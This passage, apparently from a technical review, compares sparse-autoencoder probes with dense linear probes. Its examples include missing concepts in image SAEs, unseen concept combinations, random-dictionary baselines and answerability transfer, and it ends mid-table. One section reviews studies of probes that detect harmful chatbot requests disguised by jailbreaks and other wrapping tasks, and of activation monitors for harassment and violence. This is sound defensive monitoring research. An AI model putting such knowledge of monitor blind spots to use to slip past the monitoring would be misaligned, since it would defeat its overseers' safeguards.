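Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, removed a human concept from an SAE's training data. They used Imagenette, which has ten classes of photographs, and converted each photograph into a vector of 768 numbers with the image model DINOv3. They trained some SAEs on all ten classes and others on every class except the tench, a freshwater fish. They then used the labels to look for latents that could detect the tench photographs. DINOv3 was the same throughout, so only the SAE's training lacked the concept.

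Their detection rule is simpler than a k-sparse probe. It ranks the latents by how well each one detects tench on its own, takes the best few (up to 20), and flags a photograph only if all of them are active.

| SAE | F1 with tench in SAE training | F1 with tench held out |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.98, from one latent | 0.80, from the best combination |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The other latents recovered much of the missing concept, but not all of it. The ReLU combination had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61, so the photographs it flagged were usually tench, but it missed 39% of the tench photographs.

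For example, one latent might respond to people holding something in both hands, and so also be active on photos of French horns and chain saws. Another might respond to grass and water, and so also be active on golf balls and spaniels. Only a photo of an angler holding up a fish on a riverbank would activate both, so the combination would identify tench with high precision. It would miss a tench on a kitchen table, which would activate neither latent, so its recall would be low, like that of the combination Zhang and colleagues found.

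They studied the same mechanism with artificial two-dimensional clusters. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, but seven latents together reached 0.887 because each excluded different neighbours. A latent that looks useless for a concept on its own can therefore be necessary in a good combination.

Tench was probably an easy case. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the ten classes, it was the easiest to separate from the rest with a flat boundary in the original representation, with an error of about 0.00001. A class that resembles its neighbours might be much harder to recover. On the other hand, these SAEs were trained on only nine other classes. An SAE trained on more varied photographs might have latents for fins or fishing rods, which would make a missing tench latent matter less.

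Zhang and colleagues also compared latent combinations with a linear support vector machine trained on the original representation. On Imagenette, the classifier's F1 was about 0.998, against 0.897 for the best TopK combination and 0.752 for the best ReLU combination. These figures are for Imagenette in general, not the held-out tench. The researchers warn that they did not match the supervision between the two methods. The classifier was scored on the photographs it was trained on, and it used the labels to fit a weight for each of the representation's 768 entries, whereas the SAE rule used labels only to choose latents. The gap therefore reflects both information lost in the SAE and the SAE rule's more limited use of the labels.

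A more flexible rule might not close the gap. When Zhang and colleagues tried sparse logistic regression on TopK latents, it reached its best F1 with fewer latents than the simple rule did, but that F1 was generally lower.

#### Rejecting the unfamiliar and covering the unseen

Zhang and colleagues distinguish rejecting unfamiliar inputs from covering an unseen concept. To test rejection, they generated artificial vectors that lay outside every class but resembled real ones in length and general direction. When these made up 20% of the data, 2.2% of them fell inside the region of a selected Imagenette concept. In a similar test on sentences from Yelp reviews, labelled by star rating, 0.6% of the artificial vectors fell inside a selected concept's region.

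This apparent robustness to out-of-distribution inputs came with higher error on real photographs. As the researchers gave the artificial vectors more weight in choosing latents, that error rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK. The artificial vectors also pointed in random directions, so they may have been easier to reject than real photographs of something new.

Leaving the tench class out of SAE training, as a test of coverage, changed the error for the other nine classes by at most 0.012. A chain-saw detector worked about as well without tench in the training data, but the tench detector got much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a drop in performance confined to one class could reveal a missing concept, although measuring it requires labelled examples of that class.

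A probe flags nothing when its concept is absent, and also when the concept is present but the probe fails to cover it, so a user can't tell the two cases apart. Even a detector that never flags anything has no false alarms, so a low false-alarm rate on unfamiliar inputs is poor evidence that a probe will detect an unfamiliar form of its concept.

Zhang and colleagues also found partial matches in a language model. They examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and labelled 168,964 vocabulary tokens by their first letter. For each letter, they looked for the most selective latent that was active on 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these latents closely matched the letter. The latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to track something like a "b" near the start of a token. A probe that used it might do well on ordinary words and give false alarms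 on program code.

### Known concepts in new combinations

Unfamiliar text can also combine familiar concepts in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with artificial data in which every concept is known. In its smallest case, there are three concepts, two are active at a time, and each activation has only two entries. During training, concept 1 appears with concept 2, and concept 2 appears with concept 3. The test pairs concepts 1 and 3 for the first time. The probe predicts whether the strength of concept 1 is above 0.5.

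A worked example with the same layout shows what goes wrong. Let the three concepts have directions (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,−1), and strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ between 0 and 1. The activation is then

$$h = (z_1 - z_3,\; z_2 - z_3)$$

In training, concept 3 is never active with concept 1. The first entry of $h$ therefore equals $z_1$ when concept 1 is active, and is zero or less when it isn't. A dense probe that thresholds the first entry at 0.5 classifies every training example correctly.

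When concepts 1 and 3 occur together with strengths 0.8 and 0.6, the activation is (0.2, −0.6), and the probe misses concept 1 because 0.2 is below 0.5. If both strengths are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the probe misses 75% of the positives. More training examples of the old pairs wouldn't help, because the probe already classifies them all correctly. No other linear probe can read $z_1$ alone either. It would have to ignore the directions of concepts 2 and 3, which span the whole plane, so all its weights would have to be zero.

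An SAE can fail in the same way. Suppose one latent computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1)$ and another computes $\text{ReLU}(-h_1)$. On the training pairs, they give the exact strengths of concepts 1 and 3. For the new activation they give 0.2 and 0, but the true strengths are 0.8 and 0.6. The encoder can apply a rule that works only for the training pairs, even if the dictionary has the right direction for every concept. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that, in their toy case, even SAEs trained with full supervision failed to reconstruct the unseen pair.

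Per-input sparse coding recovers the concepts because it has no trained encoder. It takes the dictionary $D$ as given and searches for a new code for each activation:

$$\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

In the example, strengths must be positive and at most two concepts can be active. Explaining (0.2, −0.6) with concepts 1 and 2 would require a strength of −0.6 for concept 2. Using concepts 2 and 3 would require −0.2 for concept 3. Only concepts 1 and 3 fit with positive strengths, which are 0.8 and 0.6. The search doesn't depend on which pairs were common in training, so a new pair is no harder to find than an old one.

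Barin-Pacela and colleagues then increased the number of concepts from 50 to as many as 10,000. With the true dictionary, sparse coding identified the label in unseen combinations with an accuracy of about 0.97 at every size. The activations therefore contained enough information to identify the label despite superposition (the packing of more concepts into an activation than it has entries).

In practice, the true dictionary is unknown. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept an SAE's learned dictionary and replaced only its encoder with the per-input search, the results hardly improved. Many of the learned directions were wrong, and a better search could not correct them. They conclude that dictionary learning is the remaining bottleneck.

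They also tried an older method of learning a dictionary, which alternates between searching for codes and updating the directions. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 0.92 accuracy on unseen combinations, against 0.83 for a dense probe. With thousands of concepts, it also failed to learn good directions and fell behind the dense probe. At 5,000 concepts, the cosine between its learned directions and the true ones was about 0.25. With 100 concepts, more training data greatly improved this method but did not close the gap for SAEs.

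It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. A new companion concept interferes strongly when an activation has only two entries, but in 2,304 dimensions, where random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, it would barely move a dense probe's score. With 100 other active concepts of equal strength, the combined interference would typically be about $0.02 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.2$ times the strength of the target concept. If all of those companions were new, they could change the decision for borderline texts but would rarely make the probe miss a strong concept. Real directions aren't random, though, and related concepts may interfere more.

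The tests on real language models used text similar to the training data, so they do not settle this. On eight classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, the older dictionary method had a mean accuracy of 95.8%, the dense probe 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

### What random dictionaries score

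A probe can do fairly well even when training could not shape its latents around concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained partly random SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 latents. The version with a random encoder matters most for probing. Training could adjust each latent's threshold and dictionary direction, but not the direction in activation space to which the latent responds.

With an average of 225 active latents per token, single-latent probes had an accuracy of 0.65 on the random encoder and 0.70 on the fully trained SAE. Guessing would give 0.50, so the random encoder achieved three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Probes on the version with random dictionary directions and a trained encoder also had an accuracy of 0.70.

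*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* includes a similar check on a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384 latents. One control has random weights and a single threshold, set so that about as many latents are active as in the original SAE. Another keeps the trained encoder but shuffles the dictionary directions among the latents. The table gives the accuracy of five-latent probes on two sets of tasks.

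| SAE | SAEBench tasks | Tasks based on Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| Trained, with shuffled dictionary directions | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Random, with the same sparsity | 0.744 | 0.745 |

Shuffling the dictionary directions ruins the reconstruction but barely changes the probing scores, because the probe never uses those directions. A high probing score is therefore no evidence that the directions are correct.

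Korznikov and colleagues attribute the strong random scores to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will have weights that happen to match a concept. The accuracies come from texts that the probe did not train on, so the selected latents carry real information about the concept and don't just fit the training labels by chance.

A rough calculation shows how random latents can do this. Among 73,728 random encoder rows in 2,304 dimensions, the row closest to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Suppose the average activations of positive and negative texts are nine standard deviations apart, and texts vary equally in every direction. A dense probe would then make almost no errors. Along the closest random row, the averages would be $9 \times 0.09 = 0.81$ standard deviations apart, which allows an accuracy of about 0.66. Real activations vary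 far less evenly across directions, but the example shows that a concept with a large effect on $h$ can be detected with moderate accuracy even when no latent represents it.

The two studies interpret their random baselines differently. Korznikov and colleagues take the small gaps between random and trained SAEs as evidence that probing scores reveal little about whether an SAE has learned meaningful latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* counts the lower scores of random SAEs in the benchmark's favour, because they separate random SAEs from trained ones. But the paper warns that readers could mistake a random SAE's score of 0.744 for that of a weak but meaningful SAE. Both results suggest comparing a probe's score with chance and with the score of a probe on a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity.

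Beating that baseline still doesn't prove that the dictionary holds the concept. A successful k-sparse probe might use a dedicated latent, a broader latent such as "skin complaint", or a combination of latents like the one that found most of the tench. These can all score well on text similar to the probe's training data, but they perform differently when the surrounding concepts change. One could find out which a side-effect probe uses by testing it on rashes that drugs did not cause and on side effects that do not involve the skin.

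## Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

People may disguise harmful requests to a chatbot, so a probe that screens for them has to work on wording that was not in its training data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this task to test whether sparse probes transfer better than dense ones. They expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents to learn fewer accidental patterns from its training data. The dense probes did better, which was one of the team's reasons for cutting back its basic research on SAEs.

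### The prompts and the probes

The target concept was harmful user intent, meaning that the user asks for something harmful or for help in causing harm. The label doesn't depend on how the model responds, so a harmful request keeps its label even if the model complies because of a jailbreak (text added to a request to stop the model from refusing it).

The training prompts came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. To test the probe on prompts unlike its training data (the out-of-distribution, or OOD, test), the researchers used other sources and disguised the requests in other ways.

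| | Training and validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | AdvBench (harmful requests), harmless prompts that sound toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | three role-plays and a computer-generated string | two other jailbreaks |
| Harmless tasks built around harmful text | counting its words; ignoring it as one item in a list | repeating it in capitals; finding synonyms |
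| Number of prompts | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

Where they had jailbreaks of different strengths, they trained on the weaker ones to make the OOD test harder.

The harmless tasks contain the same dangerous words as harmful requests, so a latent for dangerous subjects would be active on both. If half the negatives were these tasks, and the latent gave them the same distribution of values as the positives, its AUROC would be at most 0.75, even if it ranked every other negative below every positive.

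All the probes used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, the team's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. The k-sparse probes used 2 to 50 latents. The researchers chose these by difference in means or by a regression with an L1 penalty on its weights, and the two methods gave similar results. Max pooling usually worked best, but using only the marker that ends the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps because information about the request collects there.

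The SAE also helped the researchers clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two training sources responded to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. The researchers removed such formatting differences before training the final probes. They acknowledge that this may have favoured the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned these accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues found that methods simpler than an SAE can also expose such patterns.

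### What the probes scored

| Probe | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, on $h$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Dense, on $\hat{h}$ | 0.0009 lower | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| k-sparse, $k$ about 20 | near perfect | near perfect | distinctly worse |
| Single-latent | could not fit them | below dense | below dense |

The dense probe's scores are AUROCs, and the gaps in the second row are presumably measured in AUROC too. If so, the dense probe on $h$ ranked about one OOD pair in 1,000 wrongly, and the dense probe on the reconstruction about one in 20.

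No single latent could separate the training prompts as well as the dense probe did, but adding latents largely closed the gap. The study's summary gives the number needed as about 20, while its results section reports that most of the gap had closed by $k = 5$. On the OOD prompts, however, the k-sparse probes lost more accuracy than the dense probe, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

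The dense probe's near-perfect score applies to this particular set of OOD prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, on an independent set, dense probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A detector can also have a high AUROC and still perform poorly. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. The DeepMind result is therefore strong evidence about how the probes compare, but weaker evidence that a dense probe would be reliable in use.

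### The loss before any latent is selected

The k-sparse result has an obvious possible excuse, which is that the selection step picked too few latents or the wrong ones. This can't explain the result for the reconstruction. A dense probe on $\hat{h}$ draws on every active latent, so it loses only the reconstruction error. For a probe with weights $w$,

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat{h} + w \cdot (h - \hat{h})$$

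The last term is the part of the score that the SAE discards. If it is about the same for harmful and harmless prompts, discarding it has little effect on how well the probe separates them. The OOD gap of 0.048 means that the discarded part contained information that helped the probe transfer.

On familiar prompts, the gap was about 0.002, roughly one twenty-seventh as large. The same SAE can look adequate on one set of prompts and poor on another. Suppose, for example, that its dictionary has a latent for dangerous subjects and one for counting tasks, but none for harmful intent.

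| Prompt | "Danger" latent | "Counting" latent | Intent component of $h$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 0 | 1 | harmful |
| Cooking question | 0 | 0 | 0 | harmless |
| Count the words in a harmful request | 1 | 1 | 0 | harmless |
| New: put a harmful request in capitals | 1 | 0 | 0 | harmless |

A probe on the code can learn to flag a prompt when "danger" minus "counting" exceeds 0.5. This rule classifies all three kinds of training prompt correctly, but it wrongly flags the capitals task, because that task has the same code as a real harmful request. A dense probe can also use the intent component. The linear rule that separates the training prompts by the widest margin gives the three columns weights of 2/3, −2/3 and 4/3, with a threshold of 1. The capitals task scores 2/3, so the dense probe correctly does not flag it.

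In this example, a probe can work without the missing concept by relying on a substitute, but it fails when new prompts lack that substitute. Testing on held-out prompts of the old kind would not reveal the problem.

#### Missing, or spread over many latents?

Smith and colleagues cannot determine from their study whether the dictionary lacked the concept of harmful intent or represented it across many latents. They suggest four possible explanations and suspect that several apply.

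Harmful intent may be a complicated combination of simpler concepts. A k-sparse probe could then fail even with a perfect dictionary, because it would leave out some of those concepts. But the decoder adds up all the active latents, so the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ would still contain the information if it were only spread across many latents. Spreading alone therefore can't explain the 0.048 gap.

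The latents may track the relevant concepts imprecisely, or the dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions. Either problem could damage the reconstruction, and the study has no measurement that distinguishes them. A missing direction is plausible, because in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, the SAEs that missed most of the planted directions still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

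The remaining explanation is that the probe may rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts. These patterns may have latents as clear as those for the real concept, so training a sparse probe does not particularly favor the real one. The team cleaned the data of the patterns they noticed, but others may have remained.

The reconstruction probe was also trained only on the old prompts. Its lower OOD score could mean that $\hat{h}$ no longer contained the information, or that a weakened version remained and the probe relied on something else. Retraining both dense probes on labelled OOD prompts would help distinguish these cases, because a large gap would probably remain only if the SAE had removed the information.

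The language model may not have a single concept of harmful intent for a dictionary to miss. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* finds a direction that separates harmful from benign prompts in each of 12 models, and 100 labelled examples per class are enough to fit it. But it cautions that such a direction need not be a single feature that the model uses in its computation. A dense probe can produce one useful direction by adding up many weak cues.

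### Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations

The original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model may have been at a disadvantage. They were trained on the chat model's activations from ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no conversations in which the model replied. The probing task was therefore somewhat out of distribution for the SAEs, as well as partly out of distribution for the probe.

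The team tried training new SAEs on chat data alone and fine-tuning the existing ones on it. Both improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team chose fine-tuning, which was quicker. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap between the sparse and dense probes. The best single latent improved markedly and in some cases came close to the dense probe on the out-of-distribution prompts.

This suggests that the SAE's training text was part of the problem. An SAE tends to learn latents for concepts that are frequent in its training text, so fine-tuning on conversations could create or sharpen latents for concepts that are rare in web text. The rationale for training SAEs on medical text is the same.

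The reconstruction's OOD gap shrank much less, by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. If the two measurements are comparable, much of the benefit came from making information easier to find in a few latents, and less from preserving information that the original SAE had lost. This reading is tentative because "about half" is a rough summary of several probes.

The researchers added the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data, repeating them different numbers of times, but this had no significant effect on OOD performance. In other runs, they reset some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case all the existing ones already represented other concepts. This didn't noticeably help either.

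The team suspects that its setup was too noisy to detect small differences between SAEs, which makes these null results hard to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* supports that suspicion, because even the most reliable probing measure it tested was poor at separating variants of the same SAE design. The experiments show that chat data helped, but leave open whether more of it, or a better mixture, would help further.

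### Would a complete dictionary have helped?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs to remove unwanted cues from classifiers, disagreed that the sparse probe results showed a failure of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into understandable latents, sparse probes might still not transfer much better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE was.

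Suppose harmful intent is the sum of 80 independent cues of equal strength, and a perfect dictionary has one latent for each. A sparse probe that adds up 20 of these latents has a correlation of only $\sqrt{20/80} = 0.5$ with the full sum, while a dense probe can approximate the full sum. The sparse probe does worse because it leaves out 60 relevant latents, even though the dictionary is complete.

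A complete dictionary would also contain latents for accidental patterns. If nearly all the harmful training prompts used role-play, selecting latents by difference in means would pick a role-play latent.

Neel Nanda, one of the study's co-authors, replied that he had changed his mind about SAEs partly because of other evidence: failures on other practical tasks, known defects such as missing latents, and the shortage of convincing successes. He said the team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. But he maintained that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were poor.

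Marks has the better argument about the sparse probes. A gap between a dense and a k-sparse probe can arise even with a perfect dictionary, so the gap alone is not enough to show that the dictionary lacks a concept. The researchers partly concede this in the study, writing that they had become less sure whether even an optimal SAE should beat dense probes on out-of-distribution prompts.

The reconstruction result holds despite Marks's objection. If the decomposition were complete, $\hat{h}$ would equal $h$, and the two dense probes would score the same. Their scores differed, even though neither probe had to choose a small set of latents. Marks himself accepts poor reconstruction as a reason to think less of SAEs in particular. The gap shows that these SAEs lost something relevant to the task, though it doesn't show that one whole concept was missing.

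Nanda's practical point also holds. For this model and these SAEs, a dense probe would have detected harmful requests better than an SAE probe, whatever caused the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison across 113 datasets addresses more directly how far this extends to other tasks.

Marks would regard a different experiment as a fair test of interpretability, one in which a person inspects the latents and excludes those that track unwanted cues, or keeps only those that ought to matter. This uses people's ability to understand latents, while the usual k-sparse probe uses only the latents' statistics. In the role-play example, a person could delete the role-play latent without collecting any new labelled prompts. Marks and colleagues had used this approach to remove gender cues from a classifier that identified people's professions from their biographies. He acknowledges that deleting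 gendered words also works well on that task, so the task was easier than he had thought.

### What later studies add

A larger SAE trained on conversations did not remove the difficulty at OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents for GPT-4o, first on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text and then on 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. Their probes detected harassment and violence in passages that experts had labelled by hand. The SAE probes used about 1,000 latents, far more than the DeepMind probes.

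With enough training examples, SAE probes beat ordinary dense probes on text similar to their training data. The researchers then tested transfer from English to other languages and between isolated prompts and longer conversations. Among probes with the same in-distribution score, the SAE probes transferred worse than the dense probes in two of the four cases. They did worse when the language changed, but the two methods performed more similarly when the format changed.

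Using too few latents is an unlikely explanation when the probe has 1,000 of them. But the comparison is imperfect, because the SAE probes pooled over all tokens and the dense probes used only the last one. Another dense probe did match or improve on the ordinary one in all four cases. For that probe, the researchers appended a question about the category to the passage, then probed the activation at the end of the question.

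Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, report an apparently opposite result. They changed latents' values and kept the latents that affected whether the model refused a request, which left seven for Gemma-2-2B and ten for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on plainly worded harmful requests and on disguised ones that the model had failed to refuse.

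| Model and probe | Accuracy, plain requests | Accuracy, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, dense | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Gemma, refusal latents | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama, dense | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Llama, refusal latents | 0.83 | 0.66 |

However, the probes here were scored on whether they predicted refusal. The model had complied with the disguised requests, so the correct label for them was "harmless". Llama's dense probe apparently labelled 97% of them "harmful", which gave it an accuracy of 0.03. If the target had been harmful intent, the same output would have had a recall of 0.97. The Llama result is therefore compatible with DeepMind's finding that dense probes can recognise harmful intent in disguised requests.

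Gemma's dense probe would have caught only about 48% of the disguised requests by that standard. One possible reason is that its training set contained no disguised requests, whereas DeepMind's contained several kinds. The success of the refusal latents also fits Marks's view that latents are more useful when researchers choose them for what they do in the model. That success doesn't show that a dictionary contains the concept of harmful intent, because when a jailbreak works, the model doesn't refuse even though the intent is harmful.

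The DeepMind team has since made chat fine-tuning a standard part of its SAE training. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for the Gemma 3 models on pretraining text, then fine-tuned copies on conversations in which the models had written the replies. Google DeepMind confirmed in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that basic SAE research remains a lower priority for the team. The paper's main evaluations cover reconstruction, how often latents are active and how easy they are to interpret, so they don't show whether the new SAEs would close the gap on harmful requests. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice.

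## Moving probes between datasets

Smith and colleagues' OOD prompts were still requests to a chatbot. A concept can also appear in text that shares little vocabulary or format with the probe's training data. Two studies from 2025 tested how well probes transfer between datasets. One follows a single abstract concept through five datasets, and the other compares probing methods on 113 classification tasks, eight of which have a shifted test set.

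### Can the model answer the question?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, or whether a language model can answer a question from the accompanying text and its own knowledge. They chose it because it often depends on knowledge of a particular field and so looks different in each setting. They used the chat version of Gemma 2, with Gemma Scope SAEs of about 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31.

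| Dataset | Answerable example | Unanswerable example | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (short passages with questions) | Passage on early beer pumps: when was John Lofting born? | Passage on merged German schools: the question asks for a year the passage doesn't give | 1,800 |
| IDK (questions in the style of SQuAD) | Singapore reports 16 deaths: where are the deaths? | Police arrest a suspect: where was the arrest? | 484 |
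| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | A television series gets a fifteenth season: is season 14 the last? | Passage on a credit card: are two kinds of chilli the same? | 2,000 |
| Equations | n = 53, v = 90: n / v = | n = 17, u = 38: n × t = | 2,000 |
| Celebrities | Someone admires Gerard Butler: how old is he? | Someone admires "Tania Scott": how old is she? | 600 |

The researchers made the last two sets themselves. The real names belong to the 1,000 most-rated film actors since 1990, and the others are random combinations of common North American names.

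For each latent, the researchers fitted a slope and an intercept to its value at the final token of 2,000 SQuAD examples, half of them answerable. They kept the most accurate latents and applied them unchanged to the other datasets. They trained the dense probes on the same examples. They also tried combinations of up to five latents, built by adding each of the 500 best single latents to each of the 50 best groups of the previous size.

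The main results use each latent's raw value, before JumpReLU sets small values to zero. A raw value is a linear function of $h$, so a probe on one raw value is a dense probe whose direction the SAE has already fixed. The training examples only determine which of the 131,000 directions to use and where to put the threshold. If such a probe fails on new text, the direction or the threshold must be wrong, because $f$ has not removed anything. Using the values after JumpReLU gave fewer useful latents but the same overall pattern.

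The February 2025 version of the study gives these results for layer 31, with SQuAD as the training set:

| Probe | Accuracy on new SQuAD questions | Where it transferred well | Where it transferred badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single latents | about 0.8 | equations; for a few latents, also IDK and celebrities | BoolQ |
| Combinations of latents | rose as latents were added | no better than the best single latent | some combinations did worse |
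| Dense probe | about 0.9 | equations and IDK | celebrities |

At layer 20, both kinds of probe generally did worse on new content, including the equations. Rewording the instruction around the SQuAD questions in five ways made little difference to either.

Training on BoolQ made transfer considerably worse. Its unanswerable examples pair a passage with a question from another example, so a probe can succeed by detecting that their topics differ. This doesn't help with an equation that has an undefined variable, or with a SQuAD question that stays on the topic of its passage. BoolQ's unanswerable examples cover only one way a question can be unanswerable, so the poor transfer is not evidence of a fault in the dictionary.

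Some of the failures may also come from the threshold, which can be wrong for a new dataset even if the latent still separates the two classes. A user who knew that half the new questions were answerable could fix this without labels by moving the threshold to the latent's median activation on those questions. Heindrich and colleagues report accuracy, so their results do not distinguish a bad threshold from a bad direction.

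#### Five datasets, but perhaps not one concept

The dictionary did contain useful latents for each dataset. When the researchers searched each dataset separately, the best latent always had an accuracy above 0.8. Luck can't account for this, because on the 600 celebrity questions, the accuracy of a useless latent would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the best of 131,000 useless latents would reach only about 0.59. But at layer 20, the latents that worked on BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities were not the ones that the SQuAD search had found.

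Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the standard search can fail even when good latents exist. This is true of each dataset separately, but the dictionary may still lack a general latent for answerability. The best latent on the celebrity dataset may respond to famous people, as the researchers suspect, and the best latent on the equation dataset may respond to undefined variables. Each would detect answerability on its own dataset but not on the others.

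Gemma 2 itself may also lack a single direction for answerability that a probe could learn from SQuAD, since the dense probe used all of $h$ and still did badly on the celebrities. Training a dense probe on several of the datasets and testing it on one left out would help settle this. If it transferred well, the model would have a common direction, and the failure of the single latents would point to a fault in the dictionary.

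The study's conclusions changed somewhat between versions. The February abstract reports inconsistent transfer for latents and high variance for dense probes. The revised abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, written for a workshop later that year, drops the remark about dense probes and says transfer from latents ranges from almost random to better than dense probes. Heindrich's report on the grant behind the project, *Understanding SAE features using sparse feature circuits*, adds that no latent reliably beat the dense probe on all the new datasets. The February text describes the existence of good latents where dense probes failed as somewhat promising. The grant report puts more emphasis on the finding that the latents didn't represent the concept in a way that carries over.

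### Choosing a latent without new labels

The wide range of results is a practical problem because a user has to choose a latent before knowing how it will transfer. Suppose five latents each have an accuracy of 0.80 on SQuAD but would score 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 on a new dataset, where a dense probe would score 0.70. A researcher with labels for the new dataset can truthfully report that the best latent beats the dense probe by 0.10. But a user without labels can only pick one of the five at random, which gives 0.63 on average, so the dense probe is the better choice.

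More SQuAD data would not help. With 1,800 test questions, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.80 is already below 0.01. The user has a precise estimate of each latent's accuracy on SQuAD but no information about its accuracy on other datasets. In the layer-31 results, the top three latents on SQuAD happened to transfer better than the others, but in the rest of the analysis this pattern did not hold beyond the best latent.

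Adding more latents to the probe is a natural way to hedge against choosing the wrong one. Heindrich and colleagues found that combinations did no better on new datasets than the best single latent, but the user doesn't know which latent is best. A combination could therefore still be worth having if it reliably beat a typical latent from the shortlist.

Dense probes also transfer unreliably between datasets. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten of them on different random samples of the training set. The probes had very similar weights, but their accuracy on the new datasets varied strongly. Ignoring intercepts, two probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ give a text with activation vector $h$ scores that differ by $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot h$. This difference may be close to zero for every text in SQuAD, in which case we cannot tell from the training data which probe is better. If the new texts vary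 much more along $w_1 - w_2$, the two probes will score them differently.

A few labels from the new dataset would make the choice much easier. If one latent is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are independent, the difference measured on 50 labels has a standard error of about 0.09, so the user would choose the better latent about 99% of the time. But the user could also use the 50 labels to adjust a dense probe, so they don't necessarily favour the SAE.

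### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAE probes to a user's set of probing methods would improve the user's best choice when the user has to choose a method in advance. They call this the "quiver of arrows" approach, where the quiver is the set and each method is an arrow. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

The original quiver held five methods, all applied to $h$: a logistic regression on $h$ itself, another on its main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. The enlarged quiver added k-sparse probes with $k$ at 16 and 128, on SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

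For each quiver, the user picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, which played no part in fitting the probes. The comparison then uses that method's AUROC on separate test data. If $P$ is the original quiver and $P'$ the enlarged one, the benefit of the SAE is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of } P') - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of } P)$$

where "best" always means best on the validation data. Suppose the best original method has an AUROC of 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. The user would switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.02. An extra option can therefore make the result worse, which would be impossible if one simply reported the highest test score.

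With 1,024 labelled examples, about 205 are used for validation, and an AUROC of 0.9 measured on so few has a standard error of roughly 0.02. An SAE probe can easily score best in validation by luck, and testing several SAE probes makes this more likely. The researchers acknowledge that this may put SAEs at a disadvantage. But they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, without the quiver, and the SAE probe still did worse on average.

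With plenty of balanced data, the user would have switched to an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Results were no better under harder conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful improvement at any size |
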